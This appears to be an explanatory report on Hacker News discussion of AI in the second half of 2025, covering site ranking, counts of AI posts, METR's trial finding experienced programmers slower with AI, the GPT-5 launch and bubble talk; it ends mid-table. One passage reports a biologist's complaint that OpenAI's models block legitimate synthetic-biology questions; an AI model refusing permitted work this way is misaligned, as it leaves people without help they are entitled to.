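# Hacker News on AI risk, July to December 2025

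## Hacker News and how much of it was about AI in 2025

Hacker News (HN) is an American website where people post links, vote on them and discuss them. Paul Graham, a founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, launched it in February 2007, and Y Combinator still owns and funds it. Its readers are mostly programmers and people who work at startups, so many of them build products on artificial intelligence (AI) or write code with it, and some expect to lose work to it. They argued about AI frequently throughout the second half of 2025.

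Much of the argument followed four events. In July METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released its model GPT-5 on 7 August. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about AI far more capable than people, came out on 16 September. California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, on 29 September. Throughout these months users also argued about whether there was an "AI bubble", meaning more investment than AI's later earnings could justify.

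### How the site works

Any registered user can submit a link or a question, and the submission and its comments make up a thread. Other users can upvote the submission, which adds to its public score, called points, but they can't downvote it. According to the Hacker News FAQ, the basic ranking rule divides a story's points by a power of the time since it was submitted. Programmers call that exponent gravity, as *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) explains. If the exponent were 2, for example, a ten-hour-old story would need four times the points of a five-hour-old one to rank level with it. Even a very popular story therefore falls in the ranking unless it keeps getting new votes.

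A story's position depends on flags as well as votes and age. Users can flag stories they think don't belong on the site, and a moderator who posts as dang once explained how this works. Flagging requires at least 31 karma (roughly the upvotes on a user's posts minus the downvotes). Flags push a story down the page, and enough of them kill it, which closes it to new comments and hides it from anyone who hasn't chosen to see dead posts. Users can vouch for a dead post to bring it back, and moderators can switch off flags they consider unfair. Software also demotes overheated threads. The 2013 analysis described a penalty for threads with more comments than votes, and many arguments about AI fit that description.

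Moderators have sometimes lowered the ranking of stories on a whole subject. In the thread *Hacker News metrics (first rough approach)*, which edwintorok submitted in 2014, a moderator explained that the site had for a time weakly penalized stories about the US National Security Agency, to stop follow-ups from clogging the front page. A subject's share of the front page therefore depends on votes, flags, software and moderators' decisions, and an outsider who sees only the result can't separate their effects.

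Comments rank by the same rule as stories, but readers can't see their scores. Graham, posting as pg, hid them in 2011 and explained in *Poll* (pg, 2011) that he wanted to stop exchanges in which people "try to score points off one another". Poll voters opposed the change by 2,376 points to 1,772, but the scores are still hidden. One user remarked at the time that the order of the comments approximates their scores, though it does so only roughly. A comment's rank falls with age, and replies appear under the comments they answer, so a weak reply to the top comment can appear above a popular comment further down. Faded text marks comments that users have downvoted, but the only sign of support is position on the page, and readers can't tell from that whether ten people agreed or three hundred.

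### Four questions in one argument

A blog post from July 2025 shows how these threads tended to go. In *The sound of inevitability*, Tom Renner borrowed the word "inevitabilism" from Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. An inevitabilist presents a forecast as certain, so that the only sensible thing to discuss is how to prepare for it. Renner's examples were remarks by Mark Zuckerberg, the computer scientist Andrew Ng and the former IBM chief Ginni Rometty. He doubted that large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT) were the future, doubted even more that they were a desirable one, and insisted that people still had a choice. The 479-word post reached the top of Hacker News under the title "LLM Inevitabilism".

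Renner had said almost nothing about what LLMs can do, so the commenters discussed it themselves. One granted that LLMs saved time and were here to stay, but said that AI companies had found no business model to justify their spending and that the models had stopped improving much. The commenter concluded that LLMs might well end up like the microwave oven, handy for certain jobs. In reply, others discussed subscriber numbers, invented facts in the models' answers, and why supersonic airliners failed.

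At least four separate questions were in play in threads like this one:

- whether AI is useful now
- whether it will keep improving
- whether the investment in it is sound
- whether it could cause a catastrophe

Answering one of these questions settles very little about the others. Railways carried freight for generations after many of their early shareholders were ruined, and AI could likewise be useful and a terrible investment. A programmer might get nothing out of today's tools and still fear what a later system could do. The evidence also differs, because an experiment can test whether a tool speeds up work this year but not whether a future system will cause a catastrophe.

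Users had some excuse for running the questions together, because the industry also does this in its sales pitches. In the August 2025 thread "When did AI take over Hacker News?", the user davidcbc collected remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In one, as davidcbc quoted it, Altman combined a forecast of catastrophe with an investment pitch, saying that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. davidcbc considered the remarks all sales talk, though someone who took the danger seriously would read this one as an admission.

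### Perkel's count

The August thread was about a count by Zach Perkel, who directs applied AI at the firm Fractal. He had seen Renner's post at the top of the site and wanted to know how much of Hacker News was now about AI. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025) reported that he gathered 24,910 posts that had reached the top ten between 1 January 2019 and 15 August 2025. An AI model then sorted them by subject and tone. The developer newsletter faun.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?* identifies the model as GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.

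In the first quarter of 2019, 39 of the posts were about AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT late in the last quarter of 2022. There were 89 posts about AI in that quarter and 174 in the next. In the third quarter of 2025, there were already 337 by 15 August, halfway through the quarter.

Perkel's total works out at about ten posts a day, so 337 AI posts in 46 days would mean that AI took roughly seven of every ten places at the top. Users who had counted by eye mostly found a smaller share. NoboruWataya usually saw four to six AI stories in the top ten, though nine on one recent day, and ryandrake had just seen all ten. On the full front page of about thirty stories, debesyla found six, and six again a day later. Some of the gap may come from timing. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN* lists two OpenAI releases in the first week of August, a set of open models on the 5th and GPT-5 on the 7th, each with more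 than 2,000 points in a copy from August 2026. Perkel's half-quarter included both, and a count that stopped at the end of July might have found a smaller share.

Perkel dated the surge to OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 rather than to ChatGPT, on the idea that developers got interested once they had something to build on. The quarterly totals don't really support this, because GPT-4 was out for only the last two and a half weeks of the quarter in which AI posts nearly doubled.

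Perkel's model labelled 27% of the AI posts negative in the first quarter of 2025, 36% in the second and 42% in the third, the highest share in any quarter since ChatGPT came out. Gizmodo called this a "vibe shift". A user called intended quoted totals from Perkel's write-up for the whole six and a half years it covered. Of the 2,816 AI posts that reached the top in that time, 52.13% were positive, 31.46% negative and 16.41% neutral. The user asked how that fit with the idea that Hacker News was hostile to AI. The two are partly compatible, because the negative share grew quickly in 2025, though it didn't become a majority.

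### What counted as negative

Perkel had called Renner's post "pretty negative", and several users objected. After reading the post, rising-sky found it fair, said its main question was whether people wanted the future being offered, and had trouble trusting the rest of the analysis. "Question something politely? You're being negative," ryandrake complained. Dylan16807 disagreed, saying that criticism is negative by definition and that there is nothing wrong with that.

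The objectors were right about the tone of the post and probably wrong about the label. Renner did more than ask a question. Writing that you aren't convinced LLMs are the future, or the future you want, is taking a position, and a classifier with three categories has to put it in one of them. The more serious problem is that the negative category includes both mild doubt about a slogan and the claim that the whole industry is a fraud. The user johnfn made a different complaint, that Renner's text would read just as well with Bitcoin or Docker in place of LLMs, and that people had upvoted their own assumptions.

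The bias could also run the other way. In dsign's experience, ChatGPT tends to find positive feeling in nuanced writing that a person would read as negative overall, in which case Perkel's figures would understate the criticism. Either bias would distort the level more than the trend, since the same model presumably graded every quarter in the same way. A rise of fifteen points is also too big to put down to chance with hundreds of posts in a quarter. But the negative share could have risen without anyone changing their mind if essays like Renner's became more common and product announcements less common.

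A second study used a broader sample and found much more negative sentiment. For *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, Philipp Dubach (2026) ran sentiment software over 32,000 posts on all subjects and 340,000 comments. The software rated nearly 65% of the posts negative. Negative posts averaged 35.6 points, 27% more than the average of 28 for all posts. This comparison understates the gap between negative posts and the rest, because most of the posts in the overall average are negative. If both figures describe the same sample, the remaining posts must have averaged only about 14 points.

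Dubach cautioned that the classifier might lean toward negative verdicts, though five other models also produced a negative skew. "Negative" covered criticism of technology, skepticism about announcements and frustration with programming tools, and most of it was substantive, with little abuse. Dubach could not tell whether a critical framing attracts votes or whether controversial subjects attract both criticism and votes, but suspected some of each. A small fraction of posts receive most of the points on Hacker News, so a few enormous threads can shift an average a lot.

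Dubach's 65% and Perkel's 31% are weak evidence that HN treats AI more kindly than everything else, because the two used different software on different samples. There is better evidence for one kind of AI post. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (2025) examined 2,195 stories, over two years, in which people promoted AI projects hosted on GitHub, and found that the response was often positive. HN users probably respond differently to a programmer showing working code than to a company making claims about the future.

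### New submissions in 2026

Perkel counted what reached the top, while another user, beekthos (2026), counted all submissions, whether or not anyone voted for them. In an August 2026 *Show HN* post (the label for users' own projects), beekthos reported that the standalone word "AI" appeared in 10.9% of new titles in 2025 and 14.4% in 2026 up to the time of the post. When the search also included "LLM", "GPT" and the names of models and companies, the shares were 16.1% and 21.9%. The share for "AI" alone was 0.8% in January 2022 and first passed 10% in May 2025, just before the period this report covers.

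A word search is less open to dispute than a sentiment label, but it misses any AI story whose title avoids the listed words. It also counts submissions that almost nobody saw. beekthos pointed to a separate survey of the front page that found a share "quite a bit higher", and suspected that voting explained the difference. That fits Perkel's figures. Users submitted a lot of stories about AI, and AI's share was even higher among the stories they voted up.

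### Attention, tone and belief

Users' impressions of the site's mood contradict each other, so they are a poor check on any of this. In the August thread, midzer said that criticizing AI brought downvotes, and ronsor answered, "Usually saying anything positive about AI gets you downvotes." Six months later, fandorin (2026) asked in *Ask HN* why everyone on the site was so "AI-hyped".

dang has an explanation for this, which the moderator repeated in 2026. People notice the posts they dislike and give them more weight, so each camp comes away certain that the site favors the other. Hacker News makes it worse by having no separate rooms: enthusiasts and skeptics meet in the same threads, where on Reddit they could each keep to their own forum. The explanation is convincing, and it's a good reason to prefer even a crude count to anyone's general impression, including a regular reader's.

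The counts are good evidence that AI got far more attention on Hacker News in 2025 than in 2022, whichever way one measures it. They are weaker evidence of tone, for the reasons Perkel's critics and Dubach gave, and they show very little about what users believe. The site's FAQ asks users to vote for what they find intellectually interesting, so an upvote needn't mean agreement, and a popular thread about human extinction might have drawn its points from people who thought the idea absurd. The sentiment labels don't show belief either, since a complaint about a chatbot's price and a prediction that AI will kill everyone are both labelled negative. Anyone can read the site without an account, and the figures leave out readers who never vote or comment.

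## The controlled trial that found programmers slower with AI

In July 2025, Hacker News users argued about an experiment that tested whether AI helps people write software. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

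### How the trial worked

METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and offer changes to). The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each programmer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and split up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task, so nobody could choose the easier tasks for one condition. The trial randomized tasks rather than people, so the programmers worked under both conditions. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

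On tasks where AI was allowed, the programmers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. They used none in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks whose screen recordings METR checked. When they did use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with an AI chat window and a coding agent (a tool that edits files and runs commands over many steps). They usually ran it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

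On average, the programmers expected a task that takes 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it. Their estimate after the study was equivalent to 80 minutes, but the measured effect implies 119. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting 61 minutes and machine learning researchers 62. METR (2026), a follow-up, gives the confidence interval for the slowdown as 2% to 39%, or 102 to 139 minutes for this task. A slowdown is therefore likely under these conditions, but it could be trivial or severe.

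The 19% comes from a regression,

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta A + \delta \log F + \varepsilon$$

where $T$ is the time a task took, $A$ is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 if not, and $F$ is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI. The slowdown is $e^{\beta} - 1$. The raw averages differed by 34%, but by the programmers' own forecasts the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks on the AI side, and the regression corrects for that.

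Becker and colleagues included a table of what they had not shown. They didn't claim that AI fails to speed up most programmers, or people in other jobs. They also didn't rule out that later models, better ways of using the current ones, or much more practice would speed up the 16 programmers they studied. They thought small new projects and unfamiliar code might well go faster with AI.

### Willison's learning curve and Rush's reply

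The paper reached Hacker News on 10 July, in the thread "Measuring the impact of AI on experienced open-source developer productivity". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) raised one of the main objections. He thought that getting a big boost from AI tools takes far more practice than people expect, and pointed out that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor, while the one programmer with more than 50 hours of experience with it had worked faster with AI. If he was right, METR had mostly timed people who were still learning the tool.

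Nate Rush, one of the paper's two lead authors, replied as narush (2025) that some earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more experience of their tools than METR's participants, so inexperience couldn't explain why METR's result was different. This is a good reply to the idea that practice matters equally for all programming, but practice could still matter mainly on hard tasks. Another commenter suggested this, saying that any prompt works on an easy task but the result depends on the quality of the prompt in a huge codebase.

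The earlier experiments did use different tasks from METR's. In one, participants wrote a very basic web server. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports that 96 Google engineers were about 21% faster with AI on a more complex assignment, with a wide margin of error. But that assignment was still made for a study, while METR's participants were doing work they would have done anyway.

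Rush also said that the outside experts knew how experienced the participants were and still predicted large speedups. This makes Willison's explanation look a little like hindsight but doesn't refute it, because experts who misjudged the tools could also have misjudged the learning curve.

In the trial, programmers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks changed little. A short learning curve therefore seems unlikely, though one lasting hundreds of hours remains possible, as Rush agreed. Willison's best evidence was that the group with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked roughly 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second programmer told METR that they had underreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed this person down, and adding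 their tasks reduced the group's estimated speedup to roughly zero. Neither estimate is reliable, because the group has only two people even with this addition.

Rush himself said that even a trial of veteran AI users would have a problem, because people who rely on AI for years may get worse at programming without it. They would then show a large speedup partly because their unaided work had slowed down.

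Rush's guess was that several causes had combined. The paper went through 21 candidates and judged five of them likely:

- the programmers were too optimistic about AI, and so perhaps used it too much
- they already knew the code very well
- the projects were large and complicated
- the AI was unreliable (the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions)
- the AI lacked knowledge about the project that nobody had written down

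The authors warned that the study was too small to test these factors one by one, so their list is informed guesswork. Two days later Willison accepted that it was shallow to settle on a single factor, but said he couldn't resist and chose the programmers' deep knowledge of their own code.

Another complaint was that the programmers, who chose the order of their tasks after the coin flips, could have done the ones without AI while fresh and the others when tired. narush conceded that METR had no evidence either way.

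### Peter Naur and the feeling of speed

On 14 July users discussed a blog post called "AI slows down open source developers. Peter Naur can teach us why", which drew 363 points and 216 comments. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that programmers mainly build a theory of the program, an understanding of why the code is as it is and how it relates to the world outside. He said the code and its documentation record only part of this theory. If he was right, programmers who know a project well have to explain their theory to the AI or fix work done without it, and either takes time.

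Some of METR's evidence fits this explanation. One participant said the AI acted like a new contributor and made its edits in the wrong place. Another said the model lacked the information that a certain line had to stay because of an odd case in old data. The slowdown was also larger on the kinds of task participants knew best, though this comparison uses only part of the data.

The blogger went further and concluded that current AI tools "will generally slow someone down" if they are competent and understand the project. narush objected that the title should have been limited to early-2025 AI and experienced open-source developers, and that Naur's idea explained only one of several factors. The objection was fair, since by Willison's count a quarter of the participants worked faster with AI even though they too were regular contributors to their projects.

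Users also disagreed about whether the feeling of being faster was an illusion. One commenter in the first thread thought nobody who used the tools could dispute that they were useful, and said that researchers who claimed otherwise should start by explaining that experience. But the study's participants had used the tools too, for weeks, and they misjudged the effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

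An account by one of the 16 programmers, who did 19 tasks on weekends in March and April 2025, nine of them with AI, helps explain how this could happen. One of those nine, expected to take half an hour, took more than four hours. Without AI, a fix estimated at 20 minutes took six, and a job estimated at an hour took an hour and a half. When single tasks miss their estimates by that much, nobody could notice a 19% average difference from memory. The AI agent kept ignoring the project's conventions and needed constant checking, yet having it write repetitive tests felt like a game. The programmer decided afterward that AI had slowed the work while making it feel faster, and doubted that inexperience was a major reason, since the agent hadn't been hard to learn.

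Screen recordings suggest another explanation. With AI, participants spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing and idling. One commenter thought this was why participants felt they had worked less. Participants gave METR mixed reports on whether AI reduced the effort, but 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. The commenter who found the tools obviously useful may therefore have been right, since many people would accept slower work that tires them less. But the trial contradicts the belief that AI was saving these programmers time on average.

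### Why a risk evaluator timed programmers

Users mostly treated the trial as a product evaluation, and some later cited it as evidence of a bubble. METR, however, ran it because AI could speed up AI research, which depends heavily on programming. If AI makes the programmers at an AI company faster, better models arrive sooner and may speed up the research again, which leaves less time to test each model or write rules for it. METR describes the effect on programmers as "an important input to AI R&D acceleration". The slowdown was only mildly reassuring on this point, because people who maintain old open-source projects do different work from researchers at an AI company.

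Another METR measurement was more favorable to AI. In December 2025, spicypete's submission *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gave METR's estimate that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. This means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. METR gives models tasks, largely in software and AI research, and rates each task by how long it takes a human expert. Models fail more often as the tasks get longer. The submission had 75 points after about two hours.

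People easily misread the figure. Willison, posting as simonw, took it to measure how long an agent keeps working and described one of his own that had run for more than four hours. Several users corrected him, explaining that it measures how long the task takes a human expert and that the model usually needs far less time. karimQuant complained that a 50% success rate was a low bar. pugio noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was still well ahead of Opus 4.5 at 80%, so even the ranking depended on how much reliability a user wanted.

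The long time horizon and the July slowdown can both be right. Opus 4.5 was newer than any model in the trial. Tests of AI agents also tend to use self-contained tasks that a computer can grade, while the trial's participants had to satisfy the reviewers of a million-line project. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that this difference matters, because agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task from these projects right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. An automatic grader might pass work that a maintainer would still need an hour to clean up.

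Commenters in the same thread returned to Naur's question. subdavis had asked Opus to add a search feature to a hobby project. It worked on the first try after 15 minutes, but subdavis learned "essentially nothing" about how such features work. ModernMech replied that software you don't understand is close to useless, because one day the AI will fail to fix it and you will have to spend the four hours it saved you. simonw suspected that spending half an hour reading the result and asking the model questions would teach as much as building it by hand. aabhay said real knowledge came from the failed attempts that the AI had now made unnecessary. They were all arguing from their own experience, and METR's trial couldn't have detected problems that show up months later, because it timed one task at a time.

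### Measurements from 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026. When using AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both results are consistent with no effect.

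METR considered the numbers unreliable, mainly because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. The missing people and tasks were those for which programmers expected AI to help most, so the true speedup was probably larger than the estimate. It is hard to say how much larger, because programmers' expectations about AI had been wrong in the first trial.

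Larger studies have since measured output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise had other causes, and the authors' main estimate is that AI increased the number by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though the authors argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

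The study partly supports both sides of the July debate. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, much as Willison would have predicted. But practice can't explain the whole increase, because models improved during the same months and productive developers accumulate more AI-written code by producing more of everything. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12%, too little to distinguish from zero, in older ones. That matches METR's suspicion about large, mature projects.

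Becker and colleagues had warned against counting pull requests, since AI can lead people to split the same work into smaller pieces. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues had no measure of what the extra code was worth.

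Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) came closer to measuring that in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, with data on more than 100,000 developers. Using the full range of AI tools raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50% and software releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but their total use did not.

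The authors attribute the shrinkage to the stages that still need people, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that each is a poor substitute for the other. In a simplified version of their model with a single stage and equal weights, even unlimited AI-written code would raise final output by only about 26% if human effort stayed the same. A programmer could therefore be right about writing code much faster and still ship little more than before.

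METR continued to distrust self-reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and gave little weight to the company's survey of its staff, partly because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. From August to October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to study the pace of research there more directly, using internal test scores, data on computing and staffing, and about fifteen interviews.

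METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

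This is the effect METR was looking for when it timed 16 programmers, and it is much better evidence about AI companies than the July trial was. Outsiders can't check most of it, though. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, so it may not carry over to messier work such as maintaining a large open-source project. METR still thought the result mattered for risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

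## What users and investors observed: GPT-5 and the talk of a bubble

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Hacker News users judged it within hours, using OpenAI's own figures and whatever they could try themselves. The thread "GPT-5" had about 1,700 points and 1,983 comments some 15 hours after it opened, according to primaprashant (2025), who used GPT-5 to summarize the comments in *Hacker News Discussion Summary*. Before OpenAI's presentation started, mupuff1234 was already guessing that "we're gonna see a relatively incremental improvement".

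### Charts, prices and first trials

A badly drawn chart got much of the early attention. It showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs from open-source projects. GPT-5 scored 52.8% without its slower "thinking" mode and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 69.1%, but o3's bar was much shorter. Users joked that GPT-5 must have made the slide. OpenAI corrected the chart on its website, and Altman called it "a mega chart screwup". The scores were correct, so the mistake was evidence about how OpenAI checks its slides but hardly any about the model.

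Skeptics had better evidence in the correct scores. doctoboggan thought the gains over OpenAI's existing models were very small. ipnon asked whether the "2027 hard takeoff", a sudden runaway improvement in AI, had been science fiction all along, and usaar333 answered with a forecast that a model would reach 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August, which now looked far off. This was one of the few places where the launch bore directly on catastrophe, since slower progress would leave more time to prepare. The forecast did fail. Willison's *31 posts tagged “gpt-5”* gives OpenAI's best score on 19 November as 77.9%, just ahead of Google's and Anthropic's. Missing the forecast on one test is a reason to move the date back, but it doesn't show that the target is out of reach.

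Commenters also disputed OpenAI's choice of which tests to show. Its announcement for developers highlighted GPT-5's score of 96.7% on a set of simulated customer-service jobs for a telephone company. A commenter noticed that GPT-5 did worse than o3 on the airline version of the same test and called the choice cherry-picking. The OpenAI employee who had made the graphs replied that the airline test compares each answer with a single reference solution and so fails some correct ones, while the telephone test accepts any route to the right result. That is a good reason to prefer the telephone test, but the employee said only that they would "like to think" they would have preferred it before seeing the scores.

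Users mostly praised GPT-5's price, $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). thegeomaster objected that o3's output cost only $8. But throwaway0123_5 read one of OpenAI's plots as showing that GPT-5 needed about 4,000 tokens to reach 69% on SWE-bench, while o3 needed about 14,000. At those prices, the output costs about 4 cents with GPT-5 and 11 cents with o3. If the reading is right, OpenAI had cut the cost of the same result by almost two thirds, which a chart of top scores wouldn't show.

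Users who tried GPT-5 for coding reported mixed results. Before trying it, several said that Anthropic's Claude had long been better for everyday programming. In the discussion of the developer announcement, one user described asking GPT-5 for a 3D snake game that Claude usually got nearly right, and called the result "horrendous". Another told it not to nest modules (units of code), but it nested four in one file. A third compared the two models for a few hours and said GPT-5 had solved problems on which Claude kept failing. swyx, who had early access, gave it a task at which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had failed for a week. GPT-5 added logging to the program, asked swyx to run it again and found the fault in the logs.

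Trials like these can show that a model can do something or still makes a particular mistake, but they can't establish a success rate, mainly because of how people choose the tasks. swyx picked a problem that Claude had already failed, so Claude could not have won the comparison, and the snake game was a test on which Claude had already done well. Most people also ran a task only once or twice and knew which model they were grading. They didn't always know which version they had tested, because ChatGPT now routed each question to either a fast model or a slower one.

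Early access added a further bias. The firm Charlie Labs, which had been using GPT-5 for weeks, reported a surprisingly large advantage over Claude Code on ten real GitHub issues. Someone asked whether the firm had signed an agreement not to disparage the model, since such an agreement would have kept testers with bad results silent. The question was fair even if there was no agreement, because OpenAI had chosen who got access.

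Some of the complaints were about safety measures. koeng, a synthetic biologist, said OpenAI already blocked many questions in the field and would block more, and argued that people should have access to knowledge. ComplexSystems asked whether that included instructions for biological weapons. Biologists are well placed to notice when a model refuses legitimate questions, so koeng's complaint is decent evidence that the blocks hinder real work, but ordinary use can't show how often they have stopped someone dangerous.

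### Had progress slowed?

"Seems LLMs really hit the wall," demirbey05 wrote in the launch thread. Others described progress as an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The replies pointed to improvements other than raw ability. modeless thought fewer invented facts might be the biggest upgrade, but metzpapa said every actual test they had seen showed the opposite. z7 noted that GPT-5 led a public ranking of models for web development by 75 points, and said the length of the tasks it could complete fit an exponential trend.

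Nine days later, the thread *OpenAI Progress* (2025) drew 199 comments on a page where OpenAI had published successive models' answers to the same prompts. simianwords called the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 the biggest and the steps to o3 and GPT-5 incremental. stavros insisted that the biggest step was from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when the output stopped looking like random text. ralusek chose GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, and GaggiX chose o1, the first OpenAI model to reason at length before answering. Several users preferred a short story by a GPT-3 model from years earlier to GPT-5's. Users were judging the models by different criteria, such as surprise, usefulness, mathematics and prose, which helps explain why they disagreed.

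starchild3001 offered measurements instead. On a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, GPT-5 scored 1,463 and a GPT-4 model from April 2024 scored 1,323. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the expected share of wins for a model that leads by $d$ points is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

which gives GPT-5 about 69% at $d = 140$. starchild3001 also cited a rise from about 90 to 135 on IQ-style tests. NoahZuniga replied that 135 came from a public test whose questions had probably leaked into the training data, and that the score on an unpublished test was 120. Even so, 120 is a large gain on 90.

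OpenAI had released many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. In another August thread, pseudosavant listed eight of them, from 4o to GPT-4.5, and thought GPT-5 would have looked like a huge jump if it had been OpenAI's first reasoning model. More frequent releases make each step smaller even if the overall pace stays the same.

furyofantares had a more general theory of why people misjudge the pace. Years of progress on a useless technology are invisible to everyone except researchers. Then it becomes useful for one job after another, and progress feels very fast. Once it has become passable at most of them, further gains feel slow, though the underlying rate may not have changed. The theory can't show that the rate really was steady, but it explains why a user's sense of slowing is weak evidence against it.

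Reddit users also reacted badly, for partly different reasons. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI products and used a language model to label the tone of posts that mentioned a single AI model. They compared equal periods before and after each release. After GPT-5, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3, the worst result for any OpenAI release. Many posters complained that the change had disrupted their writing and coding routines. Others mourned GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced in ChatGPT and which some had treated as a companion.

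GPT-5.1, released in November, partly reversed the change, mainly because people complained less about what they had lost. The most favorable shift followed Claude 4, when the negative share fell by 10.5 points and posters talked about Claude Code, much as Hacker News users did in August. These are correlations, and the comparison periods are long enough to include other events. Still, they suggest that a bad reception can depend as much on what a company takes away or promises as on what its model can do. On Hacker News, most early complaints were about the size of the improvement. OpenAI had talked of a model close to human-level general intelligence, which set a standard GPT-5 was unlikely to meet.

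Later evidence counted against the claim that AI progress had hit a wall. By late September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Willison, had used GPT-5's thinking mode to get past an obstacle in a proof, after several wrong attempts. In January 2026 Willison wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had been incremental improvements that crossed "an invisible capability line" and opened up much harder programming problems. This is close to what furyofantares had described. In October 2025 *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika and colleagues, reported that the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the paid freelance projects in its test to the standard of a human professional. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same test.

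The skeptics were right that GPT-5 was a modest step from o3, but wrong to judge what the whole field could still do by one company's product. mattlondon had objected within weeks of the launch that the disappointment might be specific to OpenAI, while Anthropic and Google "keep delivering".

### The 95% figure

mattlondon was replying to JCM9, who thought GPT-5 might go down as the moment generative AI "jumped the shark", and that accountants would now start asking for a return on the money. The thread was about a report that seemed to give them an answer. In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), of the MIT project NANDA, wrote that companies had put $30–40 billion into generative AI and that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return". At least three threads took it up in August. JCM9 also commented in the one that rntn (2025) submitted as *GenAI FOMO has spurred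 businesses to light nearly $40B on fire*, where the only open question, in JCM9's view, was how big the bubble was.

The report doesn't show that nearly every company that tried language models gained nothing. If it did, that would mean investors had misjudged the technology. As Goedecke (2025) put it in *Is it worrying that 95% of AI enterprise projects fail?*, the enormous spending on AI depends on language models being transformative.

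Challapally and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects. Their 95% comes from the following figures, in which custom tools are ones that a company builds or buys for a particular task:

| Share of organizations that | Custom AI tools | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| investigated them | 60% | 80% |
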